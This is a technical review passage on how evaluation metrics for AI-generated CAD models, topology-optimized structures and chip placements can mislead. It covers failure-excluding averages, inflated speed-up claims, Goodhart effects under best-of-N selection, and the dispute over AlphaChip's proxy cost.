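The surface F-score measures how much of each surface lies close to the other and faces the same way. Its average cannot have fallen only because difficult parts that used to fail are now included. About 18 more outputs were valid after training, and even if all of them had scored zero, the average would have dropped only to about 0.27. Validity therefore became a poorer sign of an accurate shape once it was the training target, which is a Goodhart effect, at least if similarity is the objective.

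Chen and colleagues describe the new outputs as coarser but do not report a collapse to cubes. IoU rose slightly, so a researcher who tracked only validity and IoU would have seen both improve. Another 200 steps with DrawScore as the reward raised the surface F-score to 0.369 and validity to 90.2%.

### From a script that runs to a part that is strong enough

Berger and colleagues don't use similarity scores because they consider function more important than resemblance to a reference. Their agents design a part for a given load case, and each design must pass four stages. The script must run, and meshing software must divide the resulting shape into elements. The finite element solver must then finish, which it may not do if the part is in disconnected pieces. Finally, the safety factor must lie between 2 and 5.

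| Model | Script ran | Shape meshed | Solver finished | Safety factor from 2 to 5 | Safety factor below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.4% | 88.2% | 81.3% | 72.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.5% | 87.6% | 84.5% | 56.3% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 84.4% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 76.3% | 86.8% | 66.7% | 0% |

The last two columns come from a separate, smaller comparison, in which the remaining designs were stronger than necessary. Berger and colleagues call the "solver finished" column the finite element analysis (FEA) success rate. It measures how often the solver returned an answer, whatever the answer was. Software can compute a safety factor only after the solver has finished, so every design with a factor below 2 also counted as an FEA success. Some of those designs might still hold, since a part is expected to yield only when the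 factor drops below 1, but they lack the required margin.

Gemini 3 Pro's solver rate is higher than its meshing rate, so the solver rate is presumably a share of only the meshed shapes. If so, multiplying the first three columns gives the share of scripts that led to a finished simulation, which is between 65% and 72% for all four models.

A part with an adequate safety factor can still fail the evaluation, because it can gain strength from material outside the permitted space. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded that space in 85.7% of its designs, with an average excess equal to 39.6% of the permitted volume. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 8.7%, with an average excess of 0.1%. These violations and disconnected pieces were the most common reasons for failure.

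### Overlap with a reference grid in SPhyR

Siedler (2025), in *SPhyR*, scored structures by their overlap with a reference even though the task was to carry a load. Language models received a grid of 10 by 10 cells with a load at the top and a support at the bottom. They had to fill in the masked cells so that the structure would be stable with as little material as possible. The score is

1 − (cells that differ from the reference in the answer) / (cells that differ in the masked grid)

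When the whole structure is masked, this is the share of masked cells that match. In the easy version, where each cell is either solid or empty, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 71.59%, GPT-4.1 64.69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.39% and DeepSeek-R1 48.49%. None of these models, which were current at the time, reproduced any full structure exactly.

One of the published reference structures looks like this, with L for the load, S for the support and black squares for material:

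```
· L L L L L · · · ·
· · ■ ■ ■ · · · · ·
· · ■ ■ ■ · · · · ·
· · · ■ · · · · · ·
· · · ■ · · · · · ·
· · · ■ · · · · · ·
· · · ■ · · · · · ·
· · · ■ · · · · · ·
· · · ■ · · · · · ·
· S S S S S S · · ·
```

Of the 80 cells between the load and the support, 12 are solid. Other answers would score as follows on those 80 cells:

| Answer | Score | Exact match | Load path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with one cell missing from the stem | 98.75% | No | Broken |
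| Stem moved one cell to the right | 85% | No | Intact |
| Completely empty | 85% | No | None |
| Completely solid | 15% | No | Intact |

The broken column scores highest. The column with the shifted stem scores the same as no structure at all, even though it connects the load to the support. It would bend more than the reference because the load is off-centre. DeepSeek-R1 answered this problem with a solid block, which deserves a low mark for wasting material but is the stiffest of the four. Exact match does not reward the broken column, but it gives all four answers the same score.

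Many arrangements can carry the same load, but the benchmark stores only one of them as its reference. Siedler stopped each reference optimization after 10 iterations, so the reference may not be the best design. A reference is more useful when only one cell is masked, because the surrounding structure then largely determines the answer.

Siedler checked only by eye whether load paths were continuous. This inspection found islands of material and missing connections but produced no failure rate. A finite element analysis of such a small grid would take a fraction of a second and could have given one.

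### When similarity is the right measure

Regenwetter and colleagues, in *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, argue that design researchers adopted similarity scores from image generation, where being realistic is nearly the same as being good. A realistic design, however, can perform badly. Their example is a pair of bicycle frames so alike that most distance measures would pick them as the closest match among thousands. One frame has a small gap in its geometry, and under the same load the two frames' deflections differ by a factor of more than 100.

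They also compared three generators trained on about 4,000 bicycle frames. The first was trained only to imitate the frames, the second was also rewarded for performance and variety, and the third was trained to meet specific performance targets and avoid invalid designs. The first generator's designs were the most similar to existing frames but scored worst on every performance measure. The third generator's designs scored best on all of them, though it had an advantage on one measure because it had been trained on it.

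This trade-off depends on the quality of the examples. The frame dataset includes randomized designs, and Regenwetter and colleagues see no reason to assume that these are close to optimal, so a generator could improve on them by departing from them. References from topology optimization are much better designs. When the same researchers tested two versions of TopoDiff, one differed from the references in 11.6% of pixels and had a median compliance error of 1.99%, while the other differed in 17.3% and had a median error of 9.61%. The more similar designs performed better in this case, although the less similar ones may be more useful as starting points for further optimization.

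Similarity is close to the real objective when the task is to reproduce a given part. *CADFit* (2026) converts a surface mesh of an existing object into an editable CAD program, so a different shape would be a mistake even if it were stronger. Wang and colleagues likewise specify every dimension in their descriptions so that each description has only one correct result. Average similarity scores still need careful interpretation because published scores often cover only valid outputs, as *CADFather* (2026) notes.

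Even when the goal is to copy a part, the score has to reflect whether the copy is usable. A replacement bracket must be the right absolute size and have its bolt holes in the right places, so overlap needs to be combined with checks on dimensions and small features. An accurate copy will also be only as strong as the original, which may not be enough if the new part has to carry a larger load.

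## Averages and speed claims that leave out failed designs

An average that covers only valid or passing designs can rank two generators in the wrong order. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 problems. Model A solves 60 of them with a compliance error of 2% and fails the other 40. Model B solves the same 60 with an error of 2%, solves another 35 with an error of 12%, and fails 5. If the averages leave out failures, A scores 2% and B scores

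(60 × 2% + 35 × 12%) / 95 = 5.7%

A fails eight times as often as B but looks almost three times as accurate. B's average error is higher only because it includes 35 problems that B solved and A could not.

Selecting models by this average can therefore favour worse ones. B's score would fall from 5.7% to 2% if it returned an empty grid for the 35 harder problems. A researcher who saves several versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the lowest average may unintentionally choose a version that fails on hard problems over one that solves them approximately.

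### Why one broken design ruins a plain mean

Researchers have a good reason to leave some designs out. Take the straight bar in tension from the section on connectivity, this time with a gap across 5% of its length. Empty elements usually keep about a billionth of the stiffness of solid ones, so the bar's compliance, relative to an intact bar, is

0.95 + 0.05/10⁻⁹ ≈ 50 million

This is an error of about 5 billion percent. If 999 other designs each have an error of 1%, the mean over all 1,000 is about 5 million percent. If empty elements kept a millionth of the solid stiffness instead, the mean would be about 5,000%. The mean depends almost entirely on the stiffness assigned to empty elements.

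### Cut-offs at 1000% and 100%

In *TopoMamba*, Lou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) remove every design with a compliance error above 1000%, or more than 11 times the reference design's compliance. They call this common practice because such designs usually have no meaningful arrangement of material or violate the constraints. Their network predicts a layout in one pass, and conventional optimization then refines it. With ten refinement steps, the average error was 1.07% on a test of 1,000 problems with unfamiliar conditions. Including a single design just above the cut-off would have added one percentage point to that average, nearly doubling it. The paper does not report a failure rate or the number of designs removed, so readers cannot tell whether, or how much, the rule lowered the average.

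Lutheran and colleagues set the error limit for their 2026 transformer at 100%, because the compliance of a disconnected or nearly empty structure is too large to be physically meaningful. They don't make clear whether they counted larger errors as 100% or removed them, and the two rules can give opposite rankings. Counting each failure as 100% gives model A an average of 41.2% and model B 10.4%, which correctly puts B ahead, as would any cap above 12%.

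The published average error appears to leave out some designs. In a test with loads that vary over time, 16.6% of the designs from the best version had errors above 30%. Those designs alone would contribute at least 0.166 × 30% = 4.98% to an average over all designs, but the published average is 4.81%.

Lutheran and colleagues also leave errors above 30% out of the median. A median doesn't require this, because a huge error affects it no more than any other error in the upper half. For another version in the same test, 44.4% of designs had errors above 30%, and the median error of the rest was 4.00%. The median over all designs would have been roughly the 90th percentile of the errors that were kept.

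They do publish the share of designs with errors above 30%, and it reveals a real counterpart to models A and B. These are two sizes of their transformer, tested on the same 500 problems with static loads:

| Measure | Base version | Small version |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance error | 3.67% | 6.07% |
| Median, without errors above 30% | 0.91% | 2.92% |
| Designs with errors above 30% | 10.8% | 5.6% |

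The Base version has the better average and median but produces almost twice as many poor designs. Lutheran and colleagues suggest that the Small version offers the better balance.

Readers can lose this information when later papers copy the results. The comparison table in *TopoMamba* gives the Base version's average, median and volume error, but has no column for the share of large errors. The table's median for the Base version also leaves out errors above 30%, while its median for TopoMamba leaves out only those above 1000%.

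Copying results can also introduce mistakes. In the table by Lutheran and colleagues, TopoDiff has a median error of 2.56% and errors above 30% in 0.83% of designs. Mazé and Ahmed had reported a median error of 0.83% and errors above 30% in 2.56% of designs. The swap makes TopoDiff's large errors appear about a third as common as they were.

### Averages published beside a failure rate

Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues (2025) introduced OAT, the two-dimensional predecessor of OAT3D, in *Optimize Any Topology*. On a benchmark of random problems, they count a design as failed if its compliance error exceeds 100%, average the errors of the rest, and report the failure rate in the same table. OAT failed on 39.2% of the problems and had an average error of 8.2% on the rest. NITO, an earlier network that they retrained at a similar size, failed on 60.0% and had an average error of 13.1% on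 the rest. OAT's failures often came from small misplacements of material at a load or support. The paper's conclusion mentions a notable failure rate and cites an average error below 10% on this benchmark, but that average covers only about three-fifths of the problems.

After ten steps of conventional optimization, NITO had the lower average error (3.56% against 4.31%), but OAT had the lower failure rate (15.9% against 16.4%). If each failure counts as an error of 100%, the averages are nearly equal, at 19.4% for NITO and 19.5% for OAT.

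Chen and colleagues do the same for OAT3D. They exclude the 42.4% of designs that failed one of their checks from the averages, and the remaining designs had an average compliance error of 32.0% and a median of 23.9%. One of the checks rejects any error above 100%, so even very poor generators get moderate averages. The original NITO-3D averaged 43.5%, but over only 10 designs out of 2,000. The largest retrained version averaged 44.6% over 260 designs.

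Leaving failed designs out of an average can also hide an improvement. When Chen and colleagues generated two candidates per problem and kept the stiffer one, the failure rate fell from 42.4% to 34.8%, but the average error fell only from 32.0% to 30.9%. The newly passing designs probably had fairly large errors, which would have kept the average high.

### Averages over valid CAD programs

In CAD generation, leaving out failures is hard to avoid, because an invalid program has no shape to compare with the reference. *CADFather*, which describes an agent that rebuilds CAD programs from surface meshes, warns that when a high share of outputs are invalid, the averages cover an easier subset of parts. In its comparison on one dataset, the systems CADFit and cadrille had average IoUs of 0.914 and 0.897 over their valid outputs, but 27.5% of CADFit's outputs were invalid, compared with 0.3% of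 cadrille's. Counting invalid outputs as zero overlap lowers the averages to 0.66 for CADFit and 0.89 for cadrille.

CADFit's high invalidity ratio is partly due to a limit on computing time, because the comparison counts every unfinished search as invalid. On another benchmark, only 1.9% of CADFit's outputs were invalid, and its median IoU was higher than cadrille's even with failures counted as zero (0.859 against 0.687). A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time limit.

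In an experiment in the same paper, the usual average leaves out most of the damage. The researchers used 1,000 mechanical parts to test the effect of removing the tool that derives modelling operations directly from the target's geometry. Average IoU over valid outputs fell by only 0.02, from 0.904 to 0.882, but the share of invalid outputs rose from zero to 12.4%. A combined score for volume and surface match, with invalid outputs counted as zero, fell by 0.11.

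The invalidity ratio depends on which attempts are in the denominator. If 10 of 100 attempts produce no readable program and 9 of the other 90 produce no valid solid, the ratio is 19% over all attempts but 10% over readable programs only.

The invalidity ratio also depends on the test for validity. CADFather's programs for one set of 18,000 parts had a ratio of 0.07% under its developers' own procedure and 3.2% under the benchmark's evaluation code. The ratios differed because 576 parts exceeded the benchmark's 30-second limit for running the program and computing all the scores. Another system's evaluation accepts an output if any one of its pieces is a closed solid, then measures the overlap of that piece alone, so a part that has broken in two can count as valid.

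Even when no designs are excluded, the mean and median can favour different systems. *Pointer-CAD* (Qi, Wang et al., 2026) compares its text-to-CAD model with a larger one, CADmium. CADmium had a median Chamfer distance of 0.44 and a mean of 10.53, while the smaller version of Pointer-CAD had a median of 0.54 and a mean of 3.81. CADmium's typical part was slightly closer to the reference, but its worst parts were much further away.

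### Speed-ups that count failed designs as finished

A generator also looks faster if the clock stops before anyone checks the design. Chen and colleagues timed OAT3D against conventional optimization on the same type of GPU:

| What the time includes | Average time | Speed-up | Designs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimization | 54.9 s | – | – |
| One generated design | 1.22 s | 44.9× | 42.4% |
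| One generated design and its compliance calculation | 2.90 s | 19.0× | 42.4% |
| Better of two designs, then 10 optimization steps | 15.0 s | 3.65× | 6.45% |
| Better of two designs, then 15 optimization steps | 19.2 s | 2.86× | 3.35% |

The abstract gives both the 44.9× and 3.65× figures, and describes 3.65× as the speed-up for reaching similar compliance. After ten optimization steps, the designs that passed had an average compliance error of 2.7%.

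An engineer who needs a design for every problem could generate one, check it, and run the conventional optimizer whenever the check fails. If generating and checking take time t, the optimizer takes time T, and a fraction p of designs fail, the average time per problem is t + pT and the speed-up is

T / (t + pT)

For a single OAT3D design, this gives a speed-up of 54.9 / (2.90 + 0.424 × 54.9) = 2.1, assuming the failed problems take the optimizer an average amount of time. Even if generation were instantaneous, the speed-up could not exceed 1/p, which is 2.4 here. The designs that passed would still average 32% more compliance than the references. For the better of two designs with ten optimization steps, the same formula gives about 3.0. Refining the candidates is therefore faster overall than accepting or rejecting them as they are, even though its headline speed-up is much smaller.

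### How the classical baseline changes a speed claim

The conventional optimizer can also be slower than it needs to be. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, ran the released code of eight methods on one workstation. For OAT on a grid of 256 by 256 elements, they changed one condition at a time:

| Comparison | Speed-up of OAT |
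|---|---|
| Times published in the OAT paper | 134× |
| Both released programs on the same workstation | 78.6× |
| Same classical algorithm with a faster equation solver | 18.6× |
| Classical optimizer timed until its design is as good as OAT's | 3.47× |

In the last row, the classical design must be at least as stiff as OAT's and use no more material than OAT's volume or the prescribed volume, whichever is larger. This comparison accounts for poor designs without excluding them. If OAT returns a nearly disconnected structure, the optimizer will match its stiffness within a few iterations, so the speed-up on that problem will be small.

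On two of the five test problems, the classical optimizer did not match OAT's design within 150 iterations. Yang and Wang counted both as larger speed-ups than the three they could measure, so the median of the five is the highest measured value. Dropping the two problems would have favoured the classical optimizer.

The test is small, and it reflects the classical optimizer's best case because Yang and Wang found the matching point only after the runs had finished. Across a larger set of 25 problems and a second rule that compared only stiffness, OAT's speed advantage on this grid ranged from 1.5× to 3.5×. On a 64 by 64 grid, OAT was 0.62× as fast as the optimizer running on a GPU and 1.91× as fast as the optimizer running on a CPU.

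Generating OAT's training data and training the model also took 184 days of computing on a high-end GPU. Yang and Wang estimate that the time saved at equal quality on the larger grid would offset this after at most 5.3 million designs.

Results for the other methods varied. HGTO, which optimizes a neural network separately for each design, was 4.9 and 10.8 times as fast as its authors' classical code on the two largest meshes. But it took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the faster solver to reach the same quality on all six problems. Published times for a network that estimates heat conduction implied speed-ups of 2,280× to 24,747×, but it was 3.6 times as fast as solving the same equations directly. Another generator remained about 16,000 times as fast as the classical code from its paper at matched quality, but its designs had almost twice the compliance of fully optimized ones. That classical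 code also needed more than 4,600 finite element analyses for a fairly small problem, and Yang and Wang did not test whether a better algorithm would need fewer.

They also had language models review 57 published articles, 28 of which mainly claimed a gain in speed or cost. The models judged that 8 of the 28 compared designs of unequal quality. In 7 of those 8, the article compared the time for a network's prediction with the time for a full optimization run, although the network's designs were measurably worse. The exact number is uncertain because Yang and Wang counted 11 such cases in their own review, and the models often disagreed with one another on this point.

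Only 13 of the 57 articles reported a failure rate. The times printed in one article imply a speed-up of 3,913× for its network, with an average compliance error of 4.16%. That average excludes the 4.12% of the network's outputs that were disconnected.

### What a results table needs

A results table should give the failure rate over all attempted problems and the exact rule for leaving a design out of an average. It should also give a median over all problems, with failures ranked as the worst results, and a comparison on the problems that both models solved. Models A and B would then look like this:

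| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 100 problems | 40 | 5 |
| Average error of passing designs | 2% (60 designs) | 5.7% (95 designs) |
| Median error over all 100 problems | 2% | 2% |
| 90th percentile over all 100 problems | Failed | 12% |
| Average error on the 60 problems both solved | 2% | 2% |

The last row shows that A is no more accurate than B on the problems they both solved. Both solve more than half of the problems well, so the median does not distinguish them either, and it is useful to report a higher percentile as well.

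If one model fails almost every problem, very few problems remain that all the models passed. Requiring every generator in the OAT3D study to pass would leave at most 10 of the 2,000 problems, so it is better to compare two models at a time and report how many problems both passed.

For speed claims, Yang and Wang also ask researchers to report the classical method and its stopping rule, the hardware used for each method, and the resources used for generating data and training. Researchers should also state whether the timing includes setting up the problem, checking the design and refining it.

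## What happens when a proxy is optimized harder

Best-of-N sampling generates N designs and keeps the one with the best score, so a larger N optimizes the score harder. Whether the chosen design also improves depends on why the score differs from the objective. Random measurement error reduces the improvement, but if a few designs score well only because of a flaw in the metric, a larger N can make the chosen design worse.

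### Noise and loopholes in best-of-N sampling

Suppose the quality of a generated design and the error in measuring it are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum, as in the first section's model M = G + ξ. The score then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of eight independent standard normal values is 1.42 on average, so the highest of eight scores averages √2 × 1.42, or 2.01. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that on average, and the design with the highest score has an expected quality of 1.01.

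An exact measurement would have found a design of quality 1.42. The noisy score therefore delivers about 70% of the possible gain, although the chosen design looks twice as good as it is. In general, if score and quality are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected quality of the winner is

r × e_N

where e_N is the average of the largest of N standard normal values. Here r is about 0.71. As long as r is positive, a larger N keeps helping, because e_N keeps growing.

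Now replace the noise with a loophole. The score equals the quality exactly for 99% of designs. The other 1% have a quality of −3, which is worse than all but about one in 740 ordinary designs, but a flaw in the measure gives them a score of 6. Such a design wins whenever the sample contains one, so the expected quality of the winner is

0.99ᴺ × e_N − 3 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

| Designs generated | Noise: expected score | Noise: expected quality | Loophole: expected score | Loophole: expected quality |
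|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 3.15 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.72 | −0.98 |

With eight designs, the loophole looks harmless, and the winner is slightly better than under noise. With 100, the sample contains a loophole design 63% of the time, and on average the winner is worse than a design picked at random. The expected score keeps rising as N grows, so anyone watching only the score would see steady progress, and a trial with a small N would give little warning.

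The size of the loss depends on how bad the loophole designs are. If their quality averaged 0, like that of the other designs, the expected quality at N = 100 would be 0.92 instead of −0.98. A simple check that rejects the designs using a loophole is enough to remove it, whereas reducing noise requires a better measurement.

### Best-of-N with OAT3D on familiar problems

Chen and colleagues tried best-of-N sampling with OAT3D, their generator of three-dimensional structures. For each of their 2,000 test problems they generated up to 32 designs and kept the one with the lowest compliance. The criteria for failure were the same as before, with limits of twice the reference compliance and 0.10 of excess volume fraction, and the averages again leave out failed designs:

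| Designs per problem | Failures | Average compliance error | Average volume error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40% | 31.97% | −4.37% |
| 2 | 34.80% | 30.87% | −2.18% |
| 4 | 29.70% | 26.25% | −0.79% |
| 8 | 24.80% | 22.74% | +0.06% |
| 16 | 22.15% | 20.23% | +1.06% |
| 32 | 19.85% | 17.92% | +2.17% |

Harder selection reduced the failure rate, but by much less than it would have if every attempt had the same independent 42.4% chance of failing. In that case, all eight attempts would fail on only about 0.1% of problems. The actual rate was 24.8%, which implies that failures cluster on hard problems, where most or all of the candidates are too flexible.

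Chen and colleagues point out that selection also shifted the designs from using slightly too little material to slightly too much (last column), so the gains in stiffness are not entirely due to better shapes. In a structure whose members only stretch or shorten, compliance is inversely proportional to the amount of material, and a shift of this size would lower it by about 6%. The average compliance of the passing designs fell by about 11%, from 1.32 to 1.18 times that of the reference. The comparison is rough because the second average includes harder problems that had no passing design before.

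Selection on this scale is also slow. Generating and simulating 32 candidates one after another takes about 93 seconds, longer than conventional optimization from scratch and almost five times as long as refining the better of two candidates with 15 optimization steps. That refinement also left far fewer failures.

### The same rule on unfamiliar problems

Chen and colleagues then applied the same rule, without retraining OAT3D, to 2,000 problems from the dataset of an older generator, NITO-3D. These problems use grids of 32,000 to 48,000 elements, smaller than any in OAT3D's training data, and 84% of them prescribe more material than OAT3D was trained to use. Their loads and supports also come from a different random procedure.

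| Measure | One design | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance error of passing designs | 19.21% | 16.25% |
| Median compliance error of passing designs | 11.13% | 7.70% |
| Compliance failures | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| Volume failures | 26.2% | 40.5% |
| All failures | 40.35% | 47.05% |

Selection reduced compliance failures by more than half, as intended. But the selected designs often contained too much material, and the overall failure rate rose at low, medium and high prescribed volumes. The two compliance errors in the table still improved because they cover only the designs that passed, 1,193 with one attempt and 1,059 with eight. Comparing only those errors would make best-of-8 sampling look better.

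This is a Goodhart effect from selection alone, as the generator was the same in both columns. Compliance falls when a structure gets heavier. A bar in tension with 50% more material has two-thirds of the compliance, so a rule that selects only on compliance does not penalize extra material. This hardly mattered on OAT3D's own test set, where only one of the 2,000 single designs failed on volume alone. On the NITO-3D problems, more than a quarter of the single designs exceeded the volume limit, so there were many overweight candidates for the rule to select. These overweight designs were probably concentrated on certain problems. If each candidate had exceeded the limit independently with a probability of 26.2%, about 91% of the groups of eight would have contained at least one overweight design.

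A further experiment supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues posed the same NITO-3D problems on a grid twice as fine in every direction, which brought the number of elements into the range OAT3D had been trained on, and averaged the results back to the original grid for scoring. Volume failures fell to 0.1% for one design and 0.2% for the best of eight. The same selection rule now reduced overall failures from 26.7% to 17.0%. The rule still favoured heavier designs, but passing designs on the finer grid used only about half of the prescribed material on average, so there was room to add more.

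Enforcing the volume limit during selection would remove the harm on the original grid too. The software would first discard every candidate above the limit, which only requires summing the densities, and then choose the stiffest of the rest. If any of the eight candidates passes all the checks, the chosen one also passes, because it is within the limit and at least as stiff. A problem then counts as a failure only when all eight candidates fail, so adding candidates can never raise the failure rate.

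The limit would still allow some exploitation. For a prescribed volume fraction of 0.15, the tolerance of 0.10 allows two-thirds more material than requested, and selecting for low compliance would tend to favor designs that use it. Comparing candidates at equal volume avoids this. A few steps of conventional optimization equalize the volumes automatically, because the optimizer restores the prescribed volume. After five such steps, with only one candidate per problem, all 2,000 designs from the finer grid passed, and their average compliance error was 1.80%.

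### Wirelength in chip placement

Checking a structure's volume takes almost no computation, so a proxy that omits it is easy to correct. In chip design, the quantities missing from the usual proxy take hours to compute. A chip contains macros, which are large blocks such as memories, and far more standard cells, which are small logic gates. Placement software decides where they go. Later programs build the network that distributes the clock signal, assign the wires to regions of the chip (global routing) and draw their exact paths (detailed routing). Engineers can then calculate the chip's timing, power consumption and area with some confidence.

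Timing slack is the time left before a signal's deadline when the signal arrives, so a late signal has negative slack. The worst negative slack belongs to the signal that misses its deadline by the most, and the total negative slack is the sum of the slack of all late signals.

Most placement software minimizes the half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) instead. A net is a group of connection points, or pins, that wiring has to join. For each net, the software draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains all its pins and adds the rectangle's width and height:

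HPWL = Σ (max x − min x + max y − min y), summed over all nets

A net with pins at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3) has a bounding rectangle 4 wide and 3 high, so it contributes 7. For two or three pins, this equals the length of the shortest wiring along horizontal and vertical lines. Larger nets may need more. Four pins at the corners of the same rectangle also contribute 7, but joining them takes wiring of length at least 10.

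The more serious limitation is that HPWL gives every net the same weight. Suppose a memory has to go somewhere on a line between a processor core at 0 mm and two controllers at 3 mm. One wire connects it to the core and carries a signal with a tight deadline. Two more connect it to the controllers and have plenty of time to spare. With the memory at position x, the total wirelength is

x + 2(3 − x) = 6 − x

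The total is smallest at x = 3, where the urgent wire is longest. Moving the memory from 1 mm to 3 mm shortens the total from 5 mm to 3 mm but triples the length of the urgent wire. Because the delay of a plain wire grows roughly with the square of its length, the urgent wire becomes about nine times as slow. In this example, every improvement in the proxy makes the timing worse. In a real chip, the urgent and non-urgent nets pull components in many directions, so shortening the total could make the timing better or worse.

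### ChiPBench and the fidelity of earlier measures

ChiPBench, a benchmark released in 2024, was the first systematic test of several AI placers on finished designs. In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had relied on intermediate measures because the complete design process takes a long time. They put six AI placers through that process and found the final timing, power and area unsatisfactory. They also point to the influence of neglected factors, such as the regularity of the layout and the flow of data through the circuit.

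According to *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026), all six AI placers did worse over 20 circuits than Hier-RTLMP, a conventional placer that uses the circuit's hierarchy and data flow. The correlation between macro wirelength and worst negative slack was −0.08.

Chen and Han then examined how early in the design process a measurement becomes trustworthy. They took ten circuits, produced 20 placements of each by varying the conventional placer's settings, and carried all 200 through to detailed routing. At each stage, they ranked each circuit's 20 placements by the measure available at that point and compared that order with the final ranking by worst negative slack. They compared the two using rank correlation, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

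| Measure | Average correlation with final timing | Range over the ten circuits | Average time per placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-perimeter wirelength | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 hours |
| Timing estimate before the clock network | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 hours |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 hours |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 hours |
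| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (by definition) | – | 3.7 hours |

The metric in the second row measures the right quantity, timing, but is almost as uninformative as wirelength. Before routing, the software has to estimate how the wires will run, and the errors in those estimates are apparently large enough to hide the differences between placements. Global routing removes most of the need to estimate and takes about a twentieth of the computation of the full process.

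With only 20 placements per circuit, chance alone would produce correlations of around ±0.2, so the individual values for wirelength mean little. Their average over ten circuits is more reliable and rules out a strong relationship, but only among placements that were already reasonably good. A random arrangement would have far longer wires and presumably far worse timing, so wirelength probably distinguishes terrible placements from decent ones. An optimizer eliminates the terrible ones early and then has to choose among placements that wirelength cannot rank.

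The results for three placers that share the same basic software, DREAMPlace, show how much the choice of measure matters. The values are averages over five circuits, relative to the conventional placer, and lower is better:

| Placer | What it optimizes | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | Wirelength and density | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| DREAMPlace 4.0 | The same, with weights from timing estimates before routing | 1.17 | 1.29 |
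| PPAPlace, used during placement | Wirelength, density and predicted timing after global routing | 0.83 | 0.57 |

DREAMPlace had the shortest wirelength of the earlier methods compared, but the worst average timing. Its worst negative slack ranged from 2.90 times the conventional placer's on one circuit to 0.87 times on another, as one would expect from optimizing a measure nearly unrelated to timing. PPAPlace's routed wirelength stayed within 3% of DREAMPlace's, but its worst negative slack was about half as large, so placements with nearly the same amount of wiring can differ greatly in speed.

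PPAPlace uses a learned model to predict a circuit's timing. When Chen and Han adjusted one finished placement to improve the predicted timing, the real timing began to worsen after about 20 steps. Three of the five test circuits were related to circuits in the training data. On the other two, PPAPlace still improved on the conventional placer, but by less.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists several factors besides wirelength that affect the quality of a placement, including power delivery and the space left around macros, and proposes to capture them by inferring a reward from layouts by human experts. Such a reward can reflect considerations that nobody has written down as a formula, but it is still a proxy.

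### The dispute over Google's proxy cost

Google's reinforcement-learning placer, which its developers published in *Nature* in 2021 and later named AlphaChip, optimizes more than wirelength. An agent places the macros one at a time, and a simpler method then positions clusters of standard cells. The agent's reward is the negative of a proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, computed it as

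proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The default weight of density was halved on the advice of Google engineers. All three terms of the cost are normalized. In one layout of a small processor called Ariane, their values were 0.102, 0.518 and 0.973, which gives a weighted cost of 0.848. Wirelength supplied only 12% of that, so the agent could lower the cost much more by spreading out cells and wires than by shortening the wires. None of the terms measures timing or power directly.

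To test the proxy, Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts of Ariane that the agent had produced in a 7 nm technology, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and completed each design with commercial software. They had run a similar test earlier in an older 45 nm technology, with costs below 0.9. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, for which 1 means that the layout with the lower cost is better in every pair and 0 means that it is better in half of them:

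| Final measure | 45 nm layouts | 7 nm layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total negative slack | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Standard cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 |

A correlation of 0.090 means that the layout with the better proxy score also has the better total timing in about 55% of pairs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proxy is an unsound target for optimization.

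In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defend the method on behalf of its developers. They read the 45 nm results as a weak but positive correlation with every measure except area, which the method treats as a fixed limit and doesn't try to improve. They argue that weak proxies are common in machine learning, citing language models, which learn by predicting the next word. They object that the cut-off at 0.9 had no justification and excluded most of the critics' own results. They also consider one circuit in an old technology a poor test, since the density and congestion terms probably need different weights there. Finally, they cite another placer, AutoDMP, whose developers found that similar costs do correlate with final results.

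More broadly, they complain that the critics' original study did not run the published method. It left out pre-training on other chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early. Cheng and colleagues addressed most of this in their update. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, used 256 collection processes instead of 26, doubled the recommended number of training iterations and added the 7 nm circuits. They kept eight GPUs, which they consider sufficient based on Google's own publications.

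The objection to the cut-off has some force, because discarding high-cost layouts narrows the range of costs and so lowers the correlation. But an optimizer returns low-cost layouts, so those are the relevant ones for judging it. The small samples are a bigger weakness. With 30 layouts, correlations of 0.05 and 0.09 can't be distinguished from zero, although those for wirelength and power in the 7 nm test can.

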